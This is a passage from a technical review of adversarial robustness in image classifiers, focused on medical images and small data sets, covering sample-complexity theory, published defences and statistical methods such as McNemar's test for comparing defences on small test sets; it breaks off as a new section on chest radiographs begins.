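The distribution of the data matters as well as the number of pixels. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern, and each pixel of an image matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small. As before, one example suffices for high clean accuracy, but the number that linear classifiers need to be robust grows roughly as √d.

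One training example is enough to give a slightly non-linear classifier robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. The classifier first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1 and then applies the weights learned from that example. If an attacker with a budget of 0.9 lowers a pixel from 1 to 0.1, rounding restores it to 1. Rounding exactly undoes any attack with a budget below 1.

The pixels in MNIST digits are mostly black or white, and rounding works on them as the theory predicts. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer at the start of a network, it needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Radiographs and ultrasound scans have many shades of grey, so they are presumably closer to CIFAR-10.

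Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the gap appears in real images by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result for each subset size. On all three collections, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show where accuracy levels off, and clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy.

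A network adversarially trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified practically all of the training images correctly under attack, so it was evidently able to represent a robust classifier for those images. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that 50,000 images may be too few for a standard network to learn robustness that carries over to new images. A medical training set often has a tenth as many images or fewer.

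Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They reached the same general conclusion that robust classifiers need more examples, and even more when the data have many dimensions. They also note that most of the formal results are based on simple artificial distributions like the two above.

### When adversarial training makes things worse

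If robustness needs more data, adversarial training on few images should help less. With few examples, it can even leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training does, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. Their result concerns what they call directed attacks, which make all of their allowed changes to the part of the image that shows the class, for example by darkening a bird but not its background.

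In the linear model, one feature indicates the class, with a value of +6 or −6, for example, and all the others are noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature, by up to 4.5. Adversarial training against this attack amounts to ordinary training on examples whose informative feature has shrunk from 6 to 1.5 in magnitude. Because there are fewer training examples than features, some combination of the noise features also happens to separate the training examples. The classifier relies more on this chance pattern when the informative feature is smaller, and the pattern is useless on new data.

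With 1,000 features, 50 training examples and noise of standard deviation 1, their formula gives a robust accuracy against the attack of about 98% after ordinary training and about 70% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier does change its answer less often when someone alters the informative feature, but only because it gives that feature less weight, and it makes more errors as a result.

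Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of water birds and land birds. When the attacker could darken or brighten the bird, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training images and raised it with more. Against motion blur, it hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. The pattern was similar when the attacker placed small black squares on CIFAR-10 images, and stopping training early did not remove the effect.

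All of these attacks are visible. Clarysse and colleagues do not claim that adversarial training makes classifiers more vulnerable to the faint perturbations of FGSM or PGD, and most evidence from photographs is that it helps against them. Their result is more relevant to a shadow or a metal marker that partly hides a lesion, though they did not test medical images.

Faint perturbations bring a different problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting. In ordinary training, developers can usually keep going long after the network fits its training images without losing accuracy on new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* showed that continuing adversarial training this way can reduce robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack, on new images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first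 reduction in learning rate, then fell to 48.6% while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy on the test set fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The best remedy they found was to stop training early and keep the version of the network from around the peak. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES, a newer method that penalises a network for giving different outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Other standard remedies, such as penalties on large weights, were no better than early stopping. The one exception was adding unlabelled images, which sometimes gave a more robust network, but only at certain points in an erratic training run.

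Early stopping requires choosing when to stop, and Rice and colleagues reported the version of the network that did best on the test set. This inflates the reported robust accuracy only slightly on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but can inflate it a lot on a small medical test set. Suppose 100 saved versions of a network all have a true robust accuracy of 65% and make independent errors. The best of them would score about 66% on 10,000 test images, but about 75% on the 156 test images of BreastMNIST. Successive versions of one network make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller in both cases, but it is still about eight times larger on BreastMNIST. Choosing the version on a validation set avoids this bias, but BreastMNIST has only 78 validation images.

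### Medical networks trained on a tenth of the data

In the transfer-attack study described above, Bortsova and colleagues also tested attacks on targets trained with little data. They trained these target networks on 3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 chest radiographs or 14,892 slide images of lymph node tissue, about a tenth of what their main targets had used. They trained the surrogates on about ten times as many images as these smaller sets, none of which were used to train the targets. They pretrained half of the networks on ImageNet and initialized the rest randomly.

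The perturbation budget was about two and a half grey levels. The table gives AUC averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and over the Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 architectures. In every row, the target and surrogate models had the same starting point.

| Images | Test images | Start of training | No attack | Surrogate of same architecture | Surrogate of other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
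| Retina | 10,644 | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Retina | 10,644 | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest | 25,596 | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest | 25,596 | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lymph node | 32,768 | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lymph node | 32,768 | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the pretrained retinal networks, at 0.13, did far worse than chance. Under attack, they mostly ranked healthy eyes above diseased ones. The test set had more than 10,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain a fall of 0.75. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between attacks. In the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, the pretrained Inception-v3 had an AUC of 0.27 under FGSM and 0.08 under PGD. For DenseNet-121, the AUCs were 0.16 and 0.01.

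The network in the second row, which had a small training set and a random start, could hardly detect the disease even before the attack. Its AUC of 0.61 was not far from 0.5, which a program that gave every image the same score would have with or without an attack. The small fall to 0.60 under attack is therefore not evidence that a small training set and a random start make a network robust.

The attack was also weak for this purpose. A transfer attack changes the features on which the surrogate relies, and it works on the target only if the target relies on similar ones. Here the surrogate had learned from ten times as many images as the target and presumably used signs of disease that the target had not learned. Bortsova and colleagues never gave the attacker access to the target's parameters, so the result does not show how well the target would resist a white-box attack.

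Their main experiment supports the reading that the small-data network resisted the attack because it had learned so little. A randomly initialised network of the same design, trained on the full 39,030 retinal images, had an AUC of 0.86, which fell to 0.56 under attack from a surrogate trained on separate data. Ten times as many training images made the network much better at its task but also much easier to attack by transfer.

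The lymph node networks are a partial exception. The randomly initialised ones reached an AUC of 0.81 after training on 14,892 images and lost only 0.02 or 0.03 under transferred attacks, so poor performance cannot explain their resistance. That resistance, too, has not been tested against a white-box attack.

Pretraining on ImageNet presents developers who have few images with a trade-off. It raised the retinal AUC from 0.61 to 0.88, but it also made the target model resemble the attacker's surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues suggest considering random initialization for systems that need protection, only where performance does not suffer significantly. With 3,906 retinal images, performance would clearly suffer significantly.

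### Defences for small data sets, and the tests behind them

In *MIRST-DM*, Sun, Xian and colleagues (2022) designed a defence specifically for small collections of medical images. They combined two public sets of breast ultrasound scans into one of 1,190 images, 726 of benign and 464 of malignant tumours. They divided the images into five parts and trained five times, each time testing on a different part. Each test used about 238 images, about 93 of them of malignant tumours.

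They started from robust self-training. In its original form, this method uses a first classifier to label extra images that have no labels, and then trains on everything with a loss that adds the error on clean images to the error on attacked ones. To compare it fairly with other defences, Sun and colleagues left out the unlabelled images and kept only the combined loss. They then made two changes:

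- The network also trains on images from intermediate steps of a PGD attack, not just the final one. They reasoned that a gradual path from the clean to the attacked image is easier to learn from few examples.
- A "drop-max" layer near the start of the network passes on the second-largest value in each small region instead of the largest, which an attacker can change most easily.

The budget was 5/255. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (the share of malignant tumours detected) with precision (the share of "malignant" answers that are right) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. All the networks in the table had first learned general features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs.

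| Training method | F1, clean images | F1 under PGD | Sensitivity under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.489 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| TRADES | 0.822 | 0.366 | 0.379 |
| Robust self-training | 0.802 | 0.425 | 0.420 |
| The same, with intermediate images | 0.830 | 0.544 | 0.543 |
| Robust self-training with drop-max | 0.825 | 0.580 | 0.571 |
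| Drop-max and intermediate images (MIRST-DM) | 0.823 | 0.586 | 0.587 |

Without drop-max, the intermediate images raised sensitivity under attack from 42.0% to 54.3%, so the classifier detected 57 more of the 464 malignant tumours. The margin of error on the difference is about ±6 points, so the gain is probably real. With drop-max, the intermediate images added only 1.6 points, or about seven tumours, which is well within the margin of error, so drop-max alone accounts for nearly all of the final result.

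A program that called every tumour malignant would have an F1 score of 0.56 on these images, and no attack could change it. MIRST-DM's 0.586 under PGD is barely higher. Its score was higher, at 0.734, under a third attack, a variant of PGD by Carlini and Wagner with a different loss. But Sun and colleagues ran that attack for ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, about half of the stated budget.

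Plain adversarial training did very badly here, even on clean images. This would fit the theory that small data sets cannot support it. However, unsuitable settings may be part of the reason, because Sun and colleagues trained all the methods with the same step size and number of passes over the data, and training with another defence did not converge.

Plain adversarial training did much better in a 2021 study by Joel, Umrao and colleagues. *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* covers three sets of cancer images: 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. A third of each set was for testing, and the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of exactly 858, 560 and 1,320 lesions. The network was VGG16, a 16-layer CNN pretrained on other images. In adversarial training, a PGD attack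 altered half of the images in every batch. The table gives accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.002, about half a grey level.

| Images | Test lesions | Clean, ordinary training | Under PGD, ordinary training | Under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 858 | 75.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| Mammograms | 560 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,320 | 93.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

The gains are 41, 36 and 63 points. (The study's text gives 42.9 for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but these figures do not match the accuracies beside them.) Each accuracy after adversarial training has a margin of error between 2 and 4 points, so the test sets are easily large enough to show gains this large.

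Another problem is that the figures in the last two columns are probably too high. When Joel and colleagues raised the budget to 0.006, the accuracy of the undefended networks stopped falling at 23.57% for mammograms and 6.36% for MRI, exactly the shares of clean images that the networks had misclassified. The attack evidently pushed every image away from the network's own prediction rather than from the correct label, so misclassified images ended up classified correctly. In the mammogram test, the network had misclassified 132 lesions before the attack, and these may account for most of the 155 that counted as correct under attack at ε = 0.002. Robust accuracy as usually defined would count all 132 as failures. The true gains could therefore be larger or smaller than the ones reported.

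The 4,000 brain lesions are not independent either, because they come from 831 patients, almost five each. Joel and colleagues describe a 2:1 split of each data set without mentioning patients, so lesions from one patient may be in both parts.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images, but *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found this drop almost negligible with large image sets and a suitable network design.

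Developers with few images often use augmentation, which means training on altered copies, such as rotated or contrast-adjusted ones. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined augmentation with adversarial training in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*. Their method, RTDA, trains the network to classify attacked images correctly and penalizes differences between its outputs for the clean, augmented and attacked versions of an image. They compared RTDA with six other methods, trained five models per method and attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD.

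They concluded that RTDA was more robust to attack than the alternatives on all three of their data sets, but their detailed results support this on only one:

- On chest radiographs (6,432 images, about 1,286 for testing), plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks.
- On mammograms (9,173 images, about 1,835 for testing), RTDA was the most accurate method at every budget until the attack became so strong that all of them fell below 40%.
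- On lung ultrasound (3,119 frames, about 624 for testing), RTDA never did better than plain adversarial training, although it kept an accuracy above 70% at the largest budget, where a similar earlier method fell to about 30%.

A lead of 3 to 5 points is close to the smallest difference that a test on 1,286 radiographs can detect. If both methods score around 70% and their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±3.5 points. RTDA had a clearer advantage on images with altered contrast. Contrast can change without any attacker, and plain adversarial training does not prepare a network for that change.

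The ultrasound test set has far fewer than 624 independent images, because the frames come from only 195 videos and successive frames of a video are nearly identical. A test set with a fifth of the videos would have 39. For an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is ±3.6 points with 624 independent images but ±14 points with 39. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not say whether they kept the frames of each video together. If they did not, the networks were tested partly on scenes that were also in the training set.

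### More images without more labels

Unlike augmented copies, unlabelled images can add new patients, and the Gaussian model explains why they can be nearly as useful as labelled images. In the example with 160,000 pixels, the classifier learned from one labelled image has a clean accuracy of 99.997%, so it can label further images almost without error. If it labels nine more images and all ten are averaged, robust accuracy rises from 0.003% to over 99.99%, with only one expert label. The method works because high clean accuracy requires fewer images than robustness does, and it would fail if the first classifier were poor.

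This would suit medicine, where expert labels are often the limiting factor. But Sun and colleagues deliberately left unlabelled scans out of their comparison, and none of the three medical defence studies above measured what such images would add.

Synthetic images are the other possible source. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say that adding images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, substantially improves adversarial training. They obtained a further gain on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by having the classifier also learn from the diffusion model's internal features. *GenFormer* (2024) proposes using generated images to make vision transformers more robust on small data sets. In medical imaging, *TSynD* (2024) uses a generative model to produce images from parts of the data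 that the classifier has not yet learned well, and reports better resistance to attack.

The limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved still applies when a generator is trained only on the same few hundred scans, because their theorem covers every algorithm that starts from n examples, including one that learns from synthetic images generated from them. In practice, training methods may be far from that limit, so synthetic images could still help, and a generator pretrained on other patients' scans adds information that the small set lacks. It could also repeat its own errors in thousands of images, including those of rare diseases for which it had only a few training cases. Measuring whether the resulting classifier is more robust still requires real test images with reliable labels.

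## Comparing two defences on the 624-image pneumonia test set

Researchers evaluate defences on the paediatric pneumonia set from Guangzhou, which has 624 expert-labelled test images. A lead of three percentage points on this test set is about 19 images. Whether that is enough to call one defence better depends on the quality of the test set and how often the two defences give different predictions, and the two accuracy figures don't measure either.

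### The Guangzhou radiographs

The images come from routine care. Before the grading began, the collectors removed low-quality and unreadable scans, according to Hugging Face's *chest xray pneumonia*, the page of one public copy. (That page puts the total at 5,863 images, but the folders add up to 5,856.) *Pneumonia Detection on chest X-ray images* (2023) lists what each folder contains:

| Folder | Normal | Pneumonia | Total | Share with pneumonia |
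|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,341 | 3,875 | 5,216 | 74% |
| Validation | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Test | 234 | 390 | 624 | 62.5% |

Publications that give 5,232 training images have evidently added the validation folder to the training folder.

Sixteen validation images are too few for almost any purpose. Each one changes accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, and an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of ±21 points. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) calls the validation folder statistically insufficient and instead splits the 5,216 training images into 4,172 for training, 521 for validation and 523 for testing. This split excludes the 624 official test images, so its results are not comparable with results on them.

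Sources disagree about whether the same children appear in the training and test folders. The January version of Kermany's data page, *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification* (Kermany, 2018), described the two groups as independent patients only for the retinal scans, but the June 2018 version extended this description to the X-rays. Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, found patient numbers that occur in both folders and divided the images again by patient. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* describes PneumoniaMNIST, the MedMNIST version with a test set of the same size, as free of such overlap. Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs*, wrote that the public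 data contain no patient identifiers.

Part of the confusion may come from how the files are labelled. In the copy that Activeloop's *chest x ray image dataset* documents, the pneumonia images have patient numbers and the normal images do not. The same number in both the training and test folders may also refer to different children, since the numbering may restart in each folder. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, compared the images themselves and found no near-duplicates of test images among the training images. It therefore seems unlikely that the two sets share near-identical images, but they could still contain different radiographs of the same child.

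A better-documented problem is that the test images differ from the training images. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an image came from the training or test folder. Its AUC was 0.70 for the official folders, and 0.90 for the normal radiographs alone. The AUC would be near 0.5 for a random split of a single collection, and it was 0.54 when they split the training images themselves.

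They then trained another classifier only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and JPEG compression settings. Within the training images, it separated pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) of 99.2%. On the official test images it scored 49.6%, which is chance. Whoever prepared the training folder must have stored or processed its normal and pneumonia images differently, and that difference does not carry over to the test folder.

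A network that picks up traces of this processing will do very well if researchers pool all the images and divide them at random. Bachir and colleagues divided the images this way and, using an automated Google service, classified 574 of 582 test images correctly (98.6%). Vangala and colleagues trained a vision transformer that reached 85.8% on the official test images. Patient overlap is probably not the main reason for the gap, because Ouerhani and colleagues made a new division with no patient in both the training and test sets and still reached 97.6%. However, the three studies used different networks, and Vangala and colleagues did not show that any network relies on these traces. If one does, an attack of a few grey levels might overwrite them, and robust accuracy would then also depend on how researchers divided the images.

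On the official test set, the eight pretrained networks in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* detected at least 96% of the pneumonia cases but recognised only 56% to 67% of the normal images. A network labels an image as pneumonia when its score exceeds a threshold. Moving this threshold from the default of 0.5 to the value that had worked best on validation images changed balanced accuracy by 9 points on average. Two defences whose balanced accuracies are a few points apart may therefore differ only in where their scores lie relative to the threshold, so a fair comparison requires setting the threshold for both by the same method.

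Vangala and colleagues put the 95% interval for a single network's AUC at about ±0.02 and could not distinguish most pairs of the pretrained networks. (They give the spread among these networks as 0.026, but the AUCs in their own table run from 0.893 to 0.974.)

### A detector and an autoencoder

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a detector on these radiographs, as well as on retinal photographs and brain MRI scans. It uses the fact that random noise hardly affects a classifier, whereas an attack depends on a precise pattern of changes that noise can spoil:

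1. The classifier scores the image.
2. The detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the pixel range, which is more than the attack itself changed. It does this eight times and takes the median of the new scores.
3. If the score has moved by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image as attacked. The threshold is two standard deviations of the shifts that noise causes in clean images.

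The table gives the chest radiograph results, averaged over FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 94% | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 92% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer) | 91% | 92.2% | 4.0% |

The study gives no confidence intervals. If the transformer's rate was calculated on nearly all of the images it classified correctly, about 570, then 92.2% has a margin of error of about ±2.2 points. The detector's 7-point advantage on ResNet50V2 is then too large to be sampling error, but the transformer's 90.5% under the basic iterative method and 90.8% under PGD differ by only about two images.

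These rates cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. FGSM changed only 71% of predictions, so its rates come from far fewer than 624 images. For ResNet50V2, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also counted all 624 images, including those on which the attack failed. The detector then flagged 86.1% of the attacked images and 3.0% of the clean ones. That count is too harsh, since a failed attack does no damage if the detector misses it, but the change of denominator lowered the detection rate by 13 points, several times the margin of error.

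In their abstract, they report up to 99.8% accuracy, significantly better than existing defences. That figure is the share of attacked images flagged, not an accuracy, and it is the best single rate in their results, for DeepFool on brain scans. They compared their defence with an older detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of typical images. They report that the older detector was less accurate on all three networks and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures for it, so nobody can check whether the difference was large enough to detect with the test set.

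A bigger test set would not show how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it. The attacks in the study stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image just across the boundary between the two labels, where a little noise can push it back. An informed attacker could move the image further past the boundary, or compute the gradient over many noisy copies to find changes that survive noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska think such an attack is hard to build, but they did not try one.

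Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tried to repair attacked images instead of flagging them. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on clean radiographs, hoping it would leave out the attacker's changes. They also split the pneumonia cases into bacterial and viral, giving three classes, and attacked 100 test images per class at each of five budgets.

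The three classifiers they attacked had clean accuracies of 84% (VGG19), 86% (VGG16) and 82.6% (a combination of two smaller networks). FGSM lowered these by up to 50, 55 and 54 points, and Ashraf and colleagues concluded that VGG19 was the most resilient. If the drops are percentage points, the accuracies under attack were about 34%, 31% and 29%. VGG19 would then have classified about nine more of the 300 images correctly than VGG16, and each accuracy has a margin of error of more than 5 points. None of the three did clearly better than the 33% that a program would score on three classes of equal size by always giving the same answer.

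The autoencoder raised VGG16's and VGG19's accuracy under PGD by up to 16 points, which is larger than sampling error on 300 images. But PGD had lowered VGG16's accuracy by up to 67 points, to about 19%. If the largest gain came at the same budget as the largest drop, the autoencoder brought VGG16 to about 35%, which is again roughly the accuracy of giving every image the same label.

### The same lead with different evidence behind it

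In this invented example, two defences, A and B, face the same kind of attack on the 624 test images. A classifies 462 images correctly (74.0%) and B classifies 444 correctly (71.2%), so A leads by 18 images, or 2.9 percentage points. The table shows two of the many ways these totals can arise.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent disagreement | 402 | 60 | 42 | 120 |
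| Rare disagreement | 427 | 35 | 17 | 145 |

An image that both defences get right, or both get wrong, does not help to decide which is better. Only the discordant pairs do, which are the images that one defence gets right and the other wrong. (The attacker computes a separate perturbation against each defence, but the results still form pairs because both perturbations start from the same radiograph.)

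McNemar's test uses the discordant pairs alone. If A and B were equally good, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. For equally good defences, the lead b − c is zero on average and has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the test statistic is

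z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The p-value is the probability that equally good defences would produce a lead at least this large in either direction. With 60 against 42, a typical chance lead is √102, or about 10 images. A lead of 18 gives z = 1.78 and p ≈ 0.07. With 35 against 17, a typical chance lead is only about 7 images, so the same 18 images give z = 2.50 and p ≈ 0.01. By the customary limit of 0.05, A is significantly better when disagreement is rare but not when it is frequent. (The exact version of the test, computed from the binomial distribution, is a little more cautious and gives about 0.09 and 0.02.)

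Separate confidence intervals for the two accuracies cannot show this. Whichever row of the table is true, they run from 70.6% to 77.5% for A and from 67.6% to 74.7% for B. Because the intervals overlap widely, a reader might conclude that the defences do not differ.

The intervals are misleading because part of the uncertainty in each accuracy comes from whether the test set happened to contain easy or hard radiographs. A and B were tested on the same radiographs, so this part affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The formula for independent samples still includes it, and gives a lead of 2.9 ± 4.9 points with a p-value of about 0.25. Using it amounts to assuming that the defences' errors are unrelated, in which case they would disagree on about 249 images instead of 102 or 52.

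The appropriate interval is one for the difference itself:

(b − c)/n ± (1.96/n) · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

If the two defences disagree often, the interval for A's advantage runs from −0.3 to 6.0 points. If they disagree rarely, it runs from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Even with rare disagreement, A's true advantage could range from negligible to considerable.

McNemar's test cannot be computed from the two accuracies alone. Scores of 462 and 444 could come from anywhere between 18 and 342 discordant images, which puts the p-value anywhere from below 0.0001 to 0.33. Authors can resolve this by reporting b and c, the numbers of images that only the first or only the second defence classifies correctly. They also have to score both defences on the same images, so they can't use attack success rates or detection rates that leave out misclassified images or failed attacks.

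Like the interval for a single accuracy, McNemar's test assumes independent images and describes only the particular trained networks.

### How many images a comparison needs

The same reasoning gives the number of test images to aim for. Let q be the share of discordant images and d the true difference in accuracy. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(q/n). To be significant, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so d must equal 2.80 · √(q/n). Solving for n gives

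n ≈ 7.85 · q / d²

The 80% is the study's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For q = 0.15 and d = 0.03, the formula gives about 1,300 images, more than twice the size of the Guangzhou test set.

| Discordant share q | Images for a 2-point lead | For a 3-point lead | For a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 15% | 2,940 | 1,310 | 470 |
| 20% | 3,930 | 1,740 | 630 |
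| 40% | 7,850 | 3,490 | 1,260 |

The last row shows roughly how many test images are needed to compare two defences with unrelated errors. Researchers seldom know q before they start, but they can estimate it with a small pilot on validation images. Two variants of one method, such as the same network with and without an extra layer, will usually disagree less often than unrelated defences, so a smaller test set can detect a difference between them.

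By this formula, a study with 624 test images has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 3.5 points if the defences disagree on 10% of the images, 4.3 points if they disagree on 15%, and 5.0 points if they disagree on 20%. It will often miss smaller leads, as the next table shows for q = 0.15.

| True lead | Power with 624 images | Power with 1,308 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 15% |
| 2 points | 25% | 46% |
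| 3 points | 49% | 80% |
| 4 points | 73% | 96% |
| 5 points | 90% | over 99% |

If one defence is truly 3 percentage points better than another, the difference measured on 624 images has about an even chance of being statistically significant. Two research groups using separate sets of 624 images would disagree about half the time, even if neither made a mistake. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that two defences are equally good.

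Low power also inflates the significant differences. With 624 images and q = 0.15, a measured lead must be at least 3.0 points to be significant. If the true lead is 3 points, significant results will average 4.3 points. If it is 1 point, they will average about 3.8, because only samples that overstate the lead by at least 2 points reach significance. Journals and readers who consider only significant results will see these inflated figures.

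Researchers could test on all 5,856 radiographs by cross-validation, rotating which images are used for training and which for testing, as Sun and colleagues did with their ultrasound scans. At q = 0.15, this would lower the smallest detectable lead to about 1.4 points. But most of the test images would then come from the training folder, where file properties alone are almost enough to predict the diagnosis. The comparison might therefore measure how well each defence protects a shortcut based on those properties.

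### Choosing the winner on the test images

The comparison so far assumes that A and B were fixed before the test. If a researcher tries several defences, or several settings of one defence, and reports the best score on the test images, luck inflates that score, just as it does when the researcher picks the best of several saved versions of one network.

If ten defences all have a true robust accuracy of 70% and any two of them disagree on 15% of the images, their scores will still differ by chance. Having easier or harder radiographs in the test set moves all ten scores together, and this effect averages out over many test sets. The remaining variation is independent for each score and has a standard deviation of √(q/2n), or 1.1 points for q = 15% and n = 624. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring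 defence will score about 71.7% on average, although its true accuracy is 70%. The best and worst of the ten will be 3.4 points apart on average, or 21 images, which is more than A's lead over B in the invented example.

Suppose the researcher compares the winner with an equally good baseline that was not among the ten. About 14% of the time, McNemar's test would lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the winner is better, compared with 2.5% of the time for a single defence chosen in advance.

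The next table shows how much the best score is inflated, on average, for test sets of different sizes. In the last row, the competitors are checkpoints (saved versions) of one network, assumed to differ from each other on only 5% of the images.

| Chosen on the test images | 156 images | 624 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 defences, disagreeing on 15% of images | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
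| Best of 10 defences with unrelated errors | 5.6 points | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Best of 100 checkpoints, disagreeing on 5% of images | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

Checkpoints of the same defence agree with each other far more than different defences do, but there are more of them to choose from, so picking the best one on the test images inflates the score by about the same amount. This inflation matters most when only one defence benefits from it. If a researcher picks the best checkpoint of a new defence on the test images but uses the last checkpoint of the old one, the new defence gets an advantage of more than 1.5 points.

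In the detection study, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried five noise levels and reported the best, and they set the threshold by hand for some results. They do not mention using separate images to make these choices. Detection rates were 92% to 99%, so picking the best of five noise levels should add at most about one percentage point. That does not undermine their main result, but it could decide a close comparison with another detector.

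Besides chance, the choice of threshold can distort a comparison on the Guangzhou set. When Vangala and colleagues chose thresholds on validation images, the average balanced accuracy on the official test set was 78.7%. To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, they also chose thresholds on those images, and the average rose to 87.0%. Most of that gain came from adapting to differences between the test and training folders. They reached 86.3% without any test labels by setting the threshold so that the share of images classified as pneumonia matched an assumed share of sick children. A defence tuned on the test images could therefore beat a baseline tuned on validation images by about 8 points without being any more robust.

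Making every choice on validation images avoids both problems, but the official validation folder is too small. Two defences that disagree on 15% of images would differ on only two or three of its 16. A few hundred images held back from the training folder are much better, provided that each child's images are all in the same set, although the held-back images share the training folder's file traces.

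If ten defences must be compared with a baseline on the same test images, the researcher can divide the significance limit by ten, to 0.005. This keeps the risk of any false win at or below 5%, but it does not correct the winner's inflated score. The stricter limit also raises the factor 7.85 in the sample-size formula to 13.3. Detecting a 3-point lead at q = 0.15 then takes about 2,200 images, three and a half times the size of the Guangzhou test set.

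## A claim of equal accuracy tested on 202 chest radiographs

A hospital that installs an adversarially trained network may never face an attack, but any loss of accuracy on ordinary images would affect its patients every day. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (preprint 2020, *Nature Communications* 2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues argued that developers can avoid this loss. With enough training images and a modified network, they found no significant difference in accuracy on ordinary images between adversarial and standard training, and they called the two equivalent. A test set can support that claim only if it is large enough to rule out a difference that matters, and the main comparison on chest radiographs used 202 images.

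### Three kinds of image and three ways of training

Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each kind of image in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus dual batch normalisation, a change to the network.

| Images | Task | Collection | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs (CheXpert) | Seven findings | 191,027 frontal images for training | 202 frontal images from the official validation set |
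| Knee MRI | Healthy, partly torn or completely torn ligament | 3,081 slices from 917 scans | A random 10% of slices |
| Lung CT | Malignant tumour | 6,691 image patches from 888 scans | A random 10% of patches |
| Chest radiographs from the NIH | The same seven findings | Not used for training | 22,433 images of 6,187 patients |

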